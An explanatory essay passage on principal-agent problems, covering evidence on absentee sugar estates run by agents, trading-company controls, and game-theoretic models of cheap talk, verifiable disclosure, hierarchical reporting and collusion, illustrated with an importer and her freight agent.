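| What Smith and Forster measured | Agents' advantage across different estates | Agents' advantage within the same estate |
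|---|---|---|
| Sugar per year | 45 hogsheads more | 4 hogsheads fewer |
| Revenue per year, at constant London prices | £2,400 more | £29 more |
| Sugar, allowing for land and number of workers | About 13% more | About zero |
| Revenue, allowing for land and number of workers | About 17% more | About zero |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. The exact estimate for sugar, −3.57 hogsheads, could easily be due to chance. Agents had looked better because they tended to run better estates.

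This does not prove that agents did no harm. The estimate has a standard error of about 6 hogsheads, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 hogsheads a year to a gain of about 8. An owner would have noticed a loss of 15 from an average crop of 178. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that agents generally ruined the estates they ran.

In their 2013 working paper, Smith and Forster had instead estimated the most that each estate could have produced with its land and workers, and then measured how far it fell short. Estates run by agents fell no further short than those run by owners, and in some versions of the model they came closer to the maximum. Smith and Forster did not conclude that agents were better, because they could not tell which version was right.

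### Eight owners who left no successor

Fixed effects remove only the differences between estates that stay constant. At the Rabacca estate, output grew while the owner was in charge, and an agent took over in 1818. The owner's reasons are unknown, but if he handed over the estate because it was doing well, output influenced the choice of manager, and a simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading.

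Ideally, chance would have decided which estates got an agent. Smith and Forster found something close to this on eight estates where an owner who had been in charge died without a successor to take over, so an agent had to step in whatever the state of the crop. Records of troops in the region suggest that most deaths were from fevers such as malaria and yellow fever, which had little to do with how well an owner grew sugar. Smith and Forster also checked whether these owners' deaths were associated with output or workforce size in the previous three years, and found no sign of it.

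When John McCaul died in 1823, the crop at Belvedere dipped and then recovered. The new agent seems to have made little difference at Golden Vale, Kingstown Park and Kingswood, while the average crop at Rose Bank and Reversion was higher after the owner's death.

Smith and Forster then used the deaths to estimate the effect of an agent across the 42 estates that had begun under their owners, allowing separately for disruption in the year of a death and the year after. They estimated a gain of about 8 hogsheads, with a margin of error of more than 30. Eight deaths are too few to measure the effect precisely, as they acknowledge, but the estimate does not suggest that the first method missed a large loss.

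### What the sugar figures leave out

The crop figures were themselves reports, made for a tax by the people who ran the estates or on their behalf. The law set a penalty of £50 in local currency, but they still had a reason to declare less than the true crop. The comparison would still hold if agents and owners understated their crops equally, but if owners hid more because they paid the tax with their own money, agents would look better than they were.

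Theft is also hard to detect from the figures. Suppose an agent declares 180 hogsheads to the tax officials, ships 170 to London and sells the other ten for himself. His recorded output is 180, the same as an honest agent's would be. If he also leaves the ten out of his declaration, his recorded output falls to 170, which looks like slightly worse farming rather than theft.

Smith and Forster also had no data on costs, so they could not calculate profits. An attorney who spent £1,500 of the owner's money to produce another £1,000 of sugar would look excellent in their figures. Even an honest agent had to be paid, and Long put the pay of attorneys in Jamaica at 6%. If an estate made the same crop under an agent as it would have under its owner, the owner was poorer by that amount, although he was free to live in Britain and do something else.

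Costs could greatly reduce an owner's returns, and gross revenue alone would not show this. Smith's *Managing a West Indian Interest* examines the Lascelles family, who managed up to 24 Caribbean estates. In the 1790s, the share of revenue left after costs was low and falling, and the family's returns were below the industry average. That average presumably included many other absentees, so the shortfall cannot be attributed to the use of agents in itself.

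An agent could profit from an estate's spending on hired labour. On St Vincent, hired workers were equivalent to between 1.5% and 3.75% of the enslaved people on estates, and Smith and Forster think the lower figure is more likely. Such low numbers make the output figures more reliable, since few estates could have raised their crops with workers missing from the returns. They also suggest that John Kelly, the Golden Grove overseer who had his own gang to hire out, would have had fewer opportunities on St Vincent. Hired gangs seem to have been more common in Jamaica, where they made up about 6.4% of the enslaved population in 1832, so agents there may have cost their owners more.

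Smith and Forster also counted tenants, executors and guardians as agents. A tenant who pays a fixed rent keeps whatever else the estate earns, so his reasons to work hard are quite different from those of a salaried attorney. Their result is an average over all these arrangements, in one colony and one short period.

The study cannot show how agents treated the people they controlled. In 1817, the enslaved people on estates run by owners were 26 years old on average, compared with 27 on estates run by agents, and 51% were male on both. These figures do not show how hard anyone worked or how many had died. If Higman is right that attorneys got their results through greater coercion, some of the output that makes them look efficient came from treating enslaved people more harshly.

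The crop was what owners could check, so one would expect good sugar figures from a conscientious agent and also from many unscrupulous ones.

### How trading companies controlled distant employees

If agents on St Vincent produced as much as owners, something must have kept them working in the owner's interest, at least in producing the crop. British trading companies had faced a similar problem since the seventeenth century. Smith and Forster cite a 1990 study of the Hudson's Bay Company by the economic historians Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas as evidence that better contracts and accounts could curb abuses by distant managers.

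Hill, in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, draws on Carlos's work to explain how employees could cheat the Hudson's Bay Company. The company was founded in 1670 with a monopoly on trade around Hudson Bay, where its employees bought furs in exchange for goods such as knives and beads. An employee could use the company's goods to buy the best furs, keep them for himself and replace them with poor furs of his own. The shareholders in London would see the right number of furs and might blame the quality on a bad year.

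The company banned private trade but struggled to enforce the ban. It made employees swear oaths, which did little good, and sometimes made them post bonds, money they would forfeit if they cheated. It paid high salaries so that employees had more to lose if they were dismissed. It also kept strict accounts and searched cargo entering and leaving the bay. Eventually it recruited almost entirely from Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, hoping that men with a common background would behave better.

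Some of these controls suited Hudson Bay better than they would have suited a plantation, because the company dealt mainly in one product from one region and could search the ships. The company's survival is also weak evidence that the controls worked, because a monopoly can lose a good deal to its staff and still make money. Revisionists point out that estates under agents remained profitable, but this is open to the same objection, since an estate could also lose money to its agent and still make a profit.

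The Royal African Company, which traded in enslaved people from West Africa, relied more heavily on bonds. An agent's backers, usually not his relatives, promised to pay the company if he cheated, and the sum could reach ten times his annual salary. Disease killed many of the agents, and almost none renewed their contracts of two or three years, so the promise of a good salary later meant little to them.

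The Dutch East India Company restricted its employees' activities and shipping in much the same way, and was highly profitable until about 1672. Drawing on work by the sociologist Julia Adams, Hill argues that competition from the English East India Company then weakened the Dutch directors' control. This makes sense, since employees who can trade with someone else have less to fear from their employer, and control that depends on their having no alternative is fragile. Hill goes too far, though, in calling the Dutch company largely irrelevant by 1700, as it survived for most of another century.

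### Bonds, bonuses and reputation on the plantations

Absentee planters adopted some of the same methods. In the 1790s, the Lascelles family offered agents on its Barbados estates three-year contracts with performance bonuses that rose over time, and required them to enter into a bond. The rising bonuses gave agents more to lose if they were caught cheating. By the end of the century, owners elsewhere in the Caribbean were offering higher salaries and commissions to attract and keep experienced managers.

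These contracts may have helped, but nobody has shown how much. Smith and Forster offer them as a possible explanation for their result but did not test that explanation. The Lascelles family used them in the decade when its returns lagged behind the industry's. Perhaps it introduced them because returns were poor, in which case the improvement would have come later. A bonus for sugar would have had the same drawback as a commission.

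Accounts improved over the same period. Large estates took on specialist bookkeepers, and owners used the more detailed papers to monitor their estates and decide whether to buy or sell land and people. But men on the estate still wrote those papers, so owners did not gain an independent source of information.

Reputation, which is central to Higman's argument, could in principle restrain an attorney without any contract. If word spread that an attorney with six clients had cheated one of them, he might lose the other five as well. But this threat would restrain him only if owners found out what he had done and acted on it. Gladstone, for example, kept Frederick Cort on for years after the missionaries tried to warn him.

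## How much can a principal learn from one biased reporter?

Frederick Cort told John Gladstone that the people enslaved on Gladstone's estates were happy and contented. Cort wanted to keep his post, so he had reason to say this whether or not it was true, and Gladstone could learn very little from it. A principal can still learn from a biased reporter, but how much depends on how far his wishes differ from hers and whether he can prove what he tells her.

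*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most theoretical work on the subject studies one of two extreme cases. Either the reporter can say anything he likes, or he can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

### Advice that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a report that takes no money or effort to make and that the principal cannot check. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the reporter learns a fact, which economists call the state, that the principal does not know. He sends her a message, and she then makes a decision that affects them both.

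Suppose the importer in Leeds has to decide how much to spend on packing next season. The right amount could be anything from £0 to £10,000, with every figure equally likely. Only her freight agent in Porto knows which it is, because he has watched the carriers handle the crates. If she spends too little, bowls will break, and if she spends too much, she wastes money. The agent doesn't pay for the packing but has to deal with angry shops, so he wants her to spend £1,000 more than the right amount, whatever that is. This £1,000 is his bias, the gap between the decision he wants and the one that is best for her.

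Amounts here are fractions of £10,000. The right amount is t, the principal spends a, and the agent's bias, b, is 0.1. Her loss is (a − t)² and his is (a − t − b)², so an error of £2,000 is four times as bad as an error of £1,000. Both of them know all of this except t, which only the agent knows.

The importer would like the agent to send her the exact figure. But if she believed whatever he wrote, he would write £5,000 when the right amount was £4,000. If she anticipates this and subtracts £1,000, he should write £6,000. However much she subtracts, he gains by adding £1,000 more than that. In an equilibrium, neither would gain by changing what they do while the other carries on as before, so no equilibrium here has the agent revealing the exact amount. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates the result that, in this version of the model, full information can get through only if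 b is zero.

The agent loses from this too. If he could commit to being honest, she would spend exactly the right amount for her, and his loss would be 0.01. In their best equilibrium, his loss is about 0.04.

### "Low" and "high"

Now suppose the agent says only "low", meaning under £3,000, or "high", meaning £3,000 or more. The importer does best to spend the middle of the reported range, which is £1,500 after "low" and £6,500 after "high".

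If the right amount is exactly £3,000, the agent wants her to spend £4,000. That is halfway between the £1,500 she spends after "low" and the £6,500 she spends after "high", so he doesn't mind which word he uses. If the right amount is £2,000, he wants £3,000, which is much closer to £1,500 than to £6,500, so he truthfully says "low". He would still like to exaggerate by £1,000, but he could only do so by saying "high", which would raise her spending by £5,000, more than he wants.

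The split has to be at £3,000. If "low" meant anything under £5,000, she would spend £2,500 or £7,500. An agent who knew the right amount was £4,500 would want £5,500, which is closer to £7,500, so he would say "high", and she could no longer take "high" to mean more than £5,000. "Low" has to cover a narrower range than "high", so an agent who always wants more spending can be more precise when he admits that little is needed.

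The same reasoning gives the number of categories possible for any bias. Take two neighbouring categories of lengths ℓ and ℓ′. If the right amount lies on the boundary between them, the importer's two possible decisions are ℓ/2 below it and ℓ′/2 above it, while the agent's preferred spending is b above it. He is indifferent when

ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

So each category is longer than the one below it by 4b, a formula that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses in a benchmark for the honesty of language models. With N categories, the first of length ℓ₁, the lengths must add up to 1:

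Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first category must have positive length, so N categories are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two categories and 1.2 for three, so the agent can use at most two. With two, the first has length ℓ₁ = (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3.

Within a category of length ℓ, the importer's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the right amount falls in that category with probability ℓ. Her expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no report, she would spend £5,000 and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With full information she would lose nothing, so the biased agent's one-word report removes 63% of the loss that comes from her ignorance.

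| Agent's bias | Most categories possible | Where the splits fall | Importer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | He can give the exact amount | – | 0 |
| £200 | 5 | £400, £1,600, £3,600, £6,400 | 0.007 |
| £500 | 3 | £1,333, £4,667 | 0.016 |
| £1,000 | 2 | £3,000 | 0.031 |
| £2,000 | 2 | £1,000 | 0.061 |
| £2,500 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

At a bias of £2,500 (b = 0.25), the "low" category shrinks to nothing and she might as well not ask. This happens even though both of them want her to spend more when the carriers are rough and less when they are careful.

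Some reporters want the same thing whatever the facts are. A job applicant, for example, always wants the employer to think he is as able as possible. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that cheap talk from such a person conveys nothing, because he would choose whichever words brought the highest wage. Cort was in much the same position when Gladstone asked how he treated people. An attorney who asks for ten mules is easier to believe, because he would have no use for a hundred.

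### The most she can learn, and the least

The table shows the most the importer can learn from the agent. There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the agent's words are unrelated to the facts and the importer ignores them. Neither can do better by changing alone, because she would learn nothing by listening and he can't influence her while she ignores him. Babbling is possible even when their interests are identical.

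Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, use the philosopher David Lewis's example of Paul Revere to illustrate why agreed meanings matter. Revere watched a church belfry for lanterns that would show how British troops were setting out. The lanterns worked because he and the sexton had agreed on the code beforehand and wanted the same thing. The importer and her agent share a language, but they can't learn from it that "low" stops at £3,000. Blume and colleagues doubt that people would settle on such categories as naturally as they settle on telling the truth when their interests agree.

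There is still some reason to expect more than babbling. Suppose the importer ignores her agent and spends £5,000 on packing when he knows the crates need none. He wants her to spend £1,000, so he would rather she knew the truth and spent nothing. Sobel describes work showing that, in the standard example, the equilibrium with the most categories is the only one in which an agent who knows the right amount is zero does not wish he could reveal it.

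Crawford and Sobel's finding that a biased reporter's messages sort the facts into a limited number of ranges does not depend on the figures in this example. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that equilibria with this pattern exist, but the theorem is correct, and their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* gives a sound proof.

### Getting more from the same agent

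Besides consulting someone else or ordering an audit, the importer could stop asking her agent for advice and let him set the packing budget. He will overspend by £1,000 every time, so her loss is 0.1², or 0.01. That is a third of what she loses by listening to "low" or "high" and deciding for herself. Letting him decide is better than deciding with no information as long as his bias is below about £2,900. Absentee owners who left decisions to their attorneys may have been making a similar, sensible trade-off, though this model leaves out the new ways an attorney could find to spend the money on himself once he controlled it.

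If they will work together for many seasons, she can reward him for honesty. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* studies agreements that neither side would want to renegotiate and finds that, when both are patient, the principal settles on a compromise that favours her. She might spend £400 more than the right amount each year in return for the exact figure. Her loss would be only 0.0016. But once she has his figure, she is tempted to spend £400 less, and he will give the exact figure only if he expects her to keep to the bargain.

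The importer can also ask the agent which of two routes is rougher. Suppose each route has its own packing budget and he exaggerates equally about both. He gains nothing by naming the wrong route, because he would then get the larger budget where he wants it less. Sobel credits this idea to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who give conditions under which a ranking is credible even when neither amount would be. If the right amount for each route is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10,000, she does best to spend £6,667 on the route he names and £3,333 on the other. Her expected loss on each falls from 0.083 to 0.056. This works however large his bias is, provided it is the same on both routes.

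### When the agent can prove it

Now suppose the carrier gives the agent a signed certificate at the end of each season, stating what share of the crates arrived intact. The certificate is a verifiable report, meaning that the agent can hide it but cannot alter it, and if he shows it, he proves what the share was. He wants the importer to think the share was as high as possible, so his word alone would be useless to her.

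Suppose every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and at first she assumes an agent who sends no certificate has an average record of 50%. Any agent with a better record will then send his certificate. The agents who stay silent all have records below 50%, so she should lower her estimate for them to 25%. Now any agent with a record above 25% does better by sending his certificate too, and her estimate for the rest falls to 12.5%. Repeating this drives the estimate towards zero, until only an agent whose every crate was smashed has nothing to gain by sending his certificate. She ends up learning every agent's record, through a process economists call unravelling.

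Sobel traces models of this kind to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

It is enough for the reporter to be able to prove claims in one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she is at least as good as she sounds, but she can't prove that she is no better, because a listener might suspect her of holding back. She doesn't need to prove that, because she has no wish to seem worse than she is.

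The argument works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something. Scepticism about silence would not have helped the importer when she didn't know how many shipments there had been. The buyer also has to know which facts the salesman would prefer to hide. Sobel notes that full disclosure can fail when the reporter and listener disagree about which information counts as good.

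### When there may be nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information that need not help competitors, such as earnings forecasts. His explanation was that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and look like one with no news.

The importer faces the same difficulty if carriers sometimes forget to issue certificates. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent has one. When he sends nothing, he may be hiding a bad result or may have no result to send. Let T be the record at which an agent with a certificate is indifferent between showing it and staying silent. Her estimate after silence must then equal T. Half of all agents have no certificate and an average record of 50%, while a further share, T/2, have one and hide it, with an average record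 of T/2. So

T = (0.5 × 0.5 + T/2 × T/2) / (0.5 + T/2),

which gives T of about 0.41. An agent whose record is above 41% shows his certificate, and one with 10% keeps quiet and passes for 41%. The innocent agent whose carrier forgot also passes for 41%, although his record is 50% on average.

Even a small doubt about whether the agent has a certificate prevents full disclosure. If 90% of agents have certificates, those with records below about 24% still hide them, and if 99% have them, those with records below 9% do. The importer can reduce the problem by making the carrier issue a certificate every season or tell her whenever it issues one. If she instead asks the agent whether he received one and he says no, she is relying on cheap talk again.

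### If the importer is wrong about his bias

In the models, the importer knows her agent's bias and draws the right conclusion from it. If she wrongly believes that a £1,000 bias is £2,500 or more, she will ignore him, and her expected loss will be 0.083 instead of 0.031. If she believes every figure he sends, he will add £1,000 to the true figure, stopping at £10,000 because she knows she'll never need more. Believing him then amounts to letting him set the budget, and her expected loss is only about 0.009, less than if she had correctly allowed for his bias.

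This holds only because his bias is small. If he wanted £5,000 too much, a gullible importer would expect to lose 0.167, twice what she would lose by ignoring his letters. She needs at least a rough idea of how large his bias is before she decides how suspicious to be.

### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the cheap-talk model on mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. She earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if she chose a number higher by a fixed amount, his bias. Both knew the bias and the payoffs, and no two people played each other more than once.

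The table shows how closely messages and choices followed the secret number, alongside the theoretical maximum. A correlation of 1 means two things move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Sender's bias | Secret number and message: theory / actual | Message and choice: theory / actual | Secret number and choice: theory / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
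| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

Less information got through as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory implies. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on the messages, than the theory predicts. With a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, yet the messages senders actually sent did carry some. When the message was "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in 29%. It averaged 3.25, well below the 5 that a receiver would expect if the message carried no information.

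The receivers did not profit from this honesty. With a bias of 4, they averaged about 66 points a round, when they could have expected about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The senders earned 37 points, more than the predicted 29. The receivers had reason to listen, but they did not discount the messages enough, and Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds.

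At biases of 1.2 and 2, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than the theory predicts, but the final choices followed the secret number slightly less closely than predicted (at 1.2 the difference could be chance). Cai and Wang explain this by sorting people into types. Some senders always told the truth and others lied, while some receivers always believed what they heard and others subtracted the bias from it. Receivers chose badly when they subtracted the bias from a truthful message or believed a lie.

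One explanation for the truth-telling is that people dislike lying. Blume and colleagues quote Adam Smith's remark that breaking the rule against falsehood "naturally tends to cover with shame" the person who does it. But Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that when senders could gain from influencing the receiver, the vast majority of their truthful behaviour matched the best response to their beliefs about their opponents. If much of the honesty is calculated, a principal should not assume it will last if the agent comes to believe she reads his reports differently. The stakes in Cai and Wang's experiment were also small, with average earnings ranging across sessions from about $10 to $32, plus a $5 fee, so its results are a poor guide to what someone will write when his job is at risk.

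Principals can also be too trusting when reports are verifiable. In the disclosure experiment by Jin and colleagues, receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' stated expectations of how receivers would respond were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. A principal who fails to treat silence as bad news therefore gives her agent a reason to stay silent. If every shipment comes with a certificate, the importer can remove that reason by telling her agent in advance that she will count each missing certificate as a failure.

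## What happens to a report as it passes through several hands?

News from Porto reaches the importer through the warehouse clerk, the freight agent and the office manager. All three have limited time, which tends to reduce what she learns at every step. Each may also have interests that differ from hers. An intermediary with different interests usually reduces what she learns more, but he can sometimes help her learn more than she would have from the reporting agent alone.

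### Six people who each keep 90%

If six people pass a report upward in turn and each passes on 90% of the facts he receives, 53% of the facts (0.9⁶) reach the top. If each passes on half, 1.6% (0.5⁶) do. In the 1960s the economists Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson used this kind of reasoning to explain why large organisations are hard to run from the top. Williamson argued that the loss limits how large a firm can profitably grow.

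The calculation assumes that each person loses the same share of the facts at random, regardless of what the others lose. But colleagues often have the same habits. If all six leave out the same 10% of the facts, such as everything about breakages, 90% of the report arrives instead of 53%, but the importer never hears about a broken bowl. If they had each cut at random, the importer would have heard about half of the breakages, approximately.

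The losses may also be very unequal. If five people each pass on 99% of what they receive and a sixth passes on 10%, less than a tenth of the report arrives, and the importer should bypass that one person rather than shorten the whole chain. Some facts also matter more than others, so an office manager who cuts ten pages to one, or an AI system that summarises the work of other AI agents, may leave out nothing important.

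People also alter what they pass on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a drawing of an owl that became recognisably a cat after eighteen people had copied it, each working from the previous copy. An Econlib essayist describes telling students in Louisiana, who had seen real snow only once, that a storm in Massachusetts was a "hurricane with snow". The phrase conveyed how serious the storm was, but anyone who heard it third-hand might conclude that a blizzard is a type of hurricane.

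In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) hypothesized, without offering evidence, that changes to reports lean in one direction, so officials at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. For example, if each of six people rounds a success rate up by three points, 70% becomes 88%, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

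Downs thought that officials at the top need duplicate channels, and ways to bypass the middle levels, to find out how much the official channel distorts information. Duplicate channels also help more facts reach the top, although they look wasteful. If two chains lose facts independently, a fact with a 53% chance of surviving each chain has a 78% chance of surviving at least one. To keep the losses independent, the two chains should not both run through the same office manager.

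### An office manager with a bias

*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains in which nothing is lost by accident, but everyone may want to influence the final decision and nobody can prove what he says. Its simplest results are for pure strategies, in which a person always responds to the same message in the same way. In a mixed strategy, he chooses between responses at random, with fixed probabilities.

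When the agent with a £1,000 bias wrote to the importer directly, she spent £1,500 on packing if he said "low" (under £3,000) and £6,500 if he said "high". Now he reports to the office manager instead, who can tell her "low" or "high", whichever he said.

Suppose the office manager wants the importer to spend £2,000 too much. When he hears "low", the right amount is £1,500 on average, so he would like her to spend £3,500. That is closer to the £1,500 she spends on hearing "low" than to the £6,500 she spends on hearing "high", so he passes on "low". If he wanted an extra £3,000, he would prefer £6,500 and say "high" every time, and she would learn to ignore him. If he wanted her to spend £3,000 too little, he would always say "low", and she would learn to ignore that too. In this model he relays the message faithfully as long as the gap between her two decisions, here £5,000, is at least twice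 his bias.

Adding more intermediaries doesn't change this test. Each of them hears the same word and compares the same two decisions, so their order makes no difference. With pure strategies, they also can't improve on direct talk. Each of the agent's words leads to a definite decision, just as if he had written to the importer himself, so he will only use divisions that he could have used directly, and the intermediaries can only make those fail.

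The more biased an intermediary is, the fewer categories the agent can use in his reports. An agent with a bias of only £500 can use three categories when he writes to the importer directly, and she spends £667, £3,000 or £7,333. The smallest gap between these amounts is £2,333, so an office manager would misreport if his bias exceeded half of that, about £1,170. The agent could then use two categories, split at £4,000, until the office manager's bias passed £2,500. The importer's expected loss, in the squared units of the earlier examples, rises from 0.016 to 0.023 at the first threshold and to 0.083 at the second, the same as if she had no report.

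Adding a second intermediary can keep a message accurate even when neither intermediary would pass it on truthfully alone. In an example from the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011), the agent has a bias of £1,000 and each of two intermediaries has a bias of £8,000. Either intermediary would always say "high" if he were the only channel. Suppose instead that the agent tells both at once and both report to the importer, who spends nothing on packing if they disagree. Since both want her to spend a lot, neither gains by changing "low" to "high" on his own. This fails if they agree on a lie beforehand. It also relies on the importer treating any disagreement as a sign that the crates need no packing, which is a rather arbitrary belief.

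### When garbling helps

Any of the results for pure strategies can fail when intermediaries can choose at random. In a small example based on a formula in the appendix, the agent now wants the importer to spend £3,000 too much, so he could tell her nothing useful if he reported to her directly, while the office manager wants her to spend £1,000 too little. In one equilibrium, the agent says "low" when the right amount is under £2,000 and "high" otherwise. The office manager always passes on "low" but changes "high" to "low" 37.5% of the time. The importer spends £4,000 when she hears "low" and £6,000 when she hears "high".

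If the office manager relayed every report faithfully, the principal would spend only £1,000 after hearing "low". An agent who knew that £1,900 was right would want £4,900, so he would say "high" to get £6,000. If the office manager sometimes changes "high" to "low", the principal spends £4,000 when she hears "low", because some of those cases are expensive. The agent is then willing to say "low" when little is needed. When exactly £2,000 is needed, he wants £5,000, which is halfway between the principal's two decisions. When the office manager hears "high", the right amount averages £6,000, and he wants £1,000 less than that. This is also the halfway point, so he doesn't mind which word he passes on and is willing to choose at random.

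The table shows what happens in this kind of two-word equilibrium as the office manager's bias changes, while the agent still wants £3,000 too much.

| How much too little the office manager wants her to spend | How often he changes "high" to "low" | What she spends after "low" and "high" | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £667 or less | No useful message gets through | £5,000 either way | 0.083 |
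| £1,000 | 37.5% | £4,000 and £6,000 | 0.073 |
| £1,333 | 13% | £3,000 and £5,667 | 0.070 |
| £2,000 or more | No useful message gets through | £5,000 either way | 0.083 |

An office manager helps the importer most when his bias is moderate and runs in the opposite direction from the agent's. One who wants exactly what the importer wants is no help here, because he would never garble the message. Even the best manager helps only modestly, and the importer has to know both men's biases to interpret the message correctly.

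Ambrus and colleagues argue that the office manager need not choose at random, which answers the objection that someone who doesn't care which word he sends is unlikely to change exactly 37.5% of them. Suppose the agent and the importer are slightly unsure of his bias. If he is a little keener to save money than they expect, he always changes "high" to "low", and if he is a little less keen, he never does. Since they don't know which is true, his choice looks random to them.

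### Mediators and vague summaries

Random errors can help even when nobody introduces them on purpose. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) describes a 2007 model by Blume, Board and Kawamura in which a message sometimes arrives intact and is sometimes replaced by a random one. As in the garbling example, the errors make the listener react less strongly, so a biased sender can be more honest.

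A neutral mediator could add the errors deliberately, by following a fixed rule that both sides know. Goltsman and colleagues showed in 2009 that with any such mediator, the importer's expected loss in the packing example cannot fall below b(1 − b)/3, where b is the agent's bias as a fraction of the range and is at most one half. At a bias of £3,000 this minimum is 0.070, which the office manager with the £1,333 bias already achieves. Ivanov showed in 2010 that a suitably biased intermediary can match the best neutral mediator.

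When the agent's bias is £1,000, a mediator only reduces the principal's loss from 0.031 to 0.030. She does much better by letting the agent set the budget, which reduces her loss to 0.01. The mediator is the better choice when the bias is between £2,500 and £5,000, and above £5,000 neither helps.

A vague summary can also make people more truthful. Migrow's example fits the importer's problem if she must decide what share of her crates to reinforce. Every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be right. Two inspectors each open one crate at random and see whether it needed reinforcing, and both want her to reinforce more than she should.

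If both inspectors report directly and truthfully to the principal, she reinforces 25%, 50% or 75% of the crates, depending on whether none, one or both of the crates they checked needed it. One false report raises her decision by 25 points, so they will tell the truth only if each wants at most 12.5 points more than she would choose. If one inspector instead reports to the other, who tells her only "neither" or "at least one", she reinforces 25% or 62.5%. A false report now raises her decision by 37.5 points, which would leave an inspector who wants 15 extra points further from his goal than the truth would. Both therefore tell the truth up to a bias of 18.75 points. For biases between 12.5 and 18.75 points, she learns more from the summary than she could from the two inspectors directly. For smaller biases she should hear from both directly, because the summary leaves out detail that they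 would report truthfully.

Summaries can also stop people higher up from simply copying the views of those below. Suppose the clerk and the agent each judge whether a carrier is reliable, and each is right 70% of the time. The office manager's own information is right 75% of the time. If he knows that they both approve of the carrier, the odds in its favour are 49 to 9, and contrary information of his own, which counts for only 3 to 1 against, can't outweigh them. He will approve the carrier whatever his own information suggests, so the people above him learn nothing new from his approval. Economists call a run of such copied opinions an information cascade.

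If an intermediary receives only a joint recommendation, with a coin toss to settle any disagreement, he knows it is right 70% of the time. He therefore follows his own judgement, which is right 75% of the time, and his superiors get a new opinion. With all the details, he would have been right about 80% of the time, so withholding them helps only if enough people above him can combine several independent opinions.

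### Certificates that have to pass through an opponent

An intermediary with the opposite bias to the agent's can help when reports are cheap talk, but can do serious damage when they are verifiable. The importer can make her agent hand over the carrier's certificates by assuming the worst whenever one is missing. This still works if the certificates pass through people who, like the agent, want her to think well of the shipments.

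But suppose the office manager wants her to hire a rival firm. If no certificate arrives, the agent may have hidden a bad one or the office manager may have hidden a good one. If she assumes it was bad, the office manager gets what he wants, but if she assumes it was good, she rewards the agent for hiding failures. In *Persuasion in Networks*, Squintani (2024) proves that a single chain reliably delivers verifiable information in full only if everyone on it is biased in the same direction relative to the principal. If some are biased the other way and the biases are large enough, no information gets through.

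### When hiding a finding pays both sides

A supervisor can make a deal with the person he supervises. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) describes a worker who makes parts and a production engineer who tests a sample of them. Their employer can't judge the parts' quality herself when she pays the worker.

If the two men can't make side deals, she can pay the engineer a flat salary. He then gains nothing by lying, so she learns everything he knows and can pay the worker according to the results.

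Suppose the employer pays the worker a £500 bonus if the engineer reports no faults (the figures are invented). If the engineer finds faults, reporting them costs the worker £500 and earns the engineer nothing. Both would be better off if the worker paid the engineer £200 to keep quiet. In Tirole's extreme version, the employer sees only that the parts have arrived, and the engineer can always understate the number of faults. His reports are then worthless to her, and she might as well not hire him.

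If the engineer can hide faults but not invent them, she can get him to report them by paying him for each fault he reports. She has to offer at least £500, since the worker would pay up to that much for his silence. The money she saves on the worker's bonus then goes to the engineer. If the worker can repay him only in favours, and a favour that costs the worker £1 is worth 60p to the engineer, £300 is enough.

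She can recover some of this by paying the engineer a lower salary. But his income now depends on how many faults he happens to find, and if he dislikes risk, she has to compensate him for bearing it. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in Tirole's model as a compromise between preventing collusion and insuring the supervisor. She could also cut the worker's bonus to £200, which would make silence less valuable but give the worker less reason to make good parts. Tirole thinks this may help explain why employers use weaker incentives than economic theory suggests.

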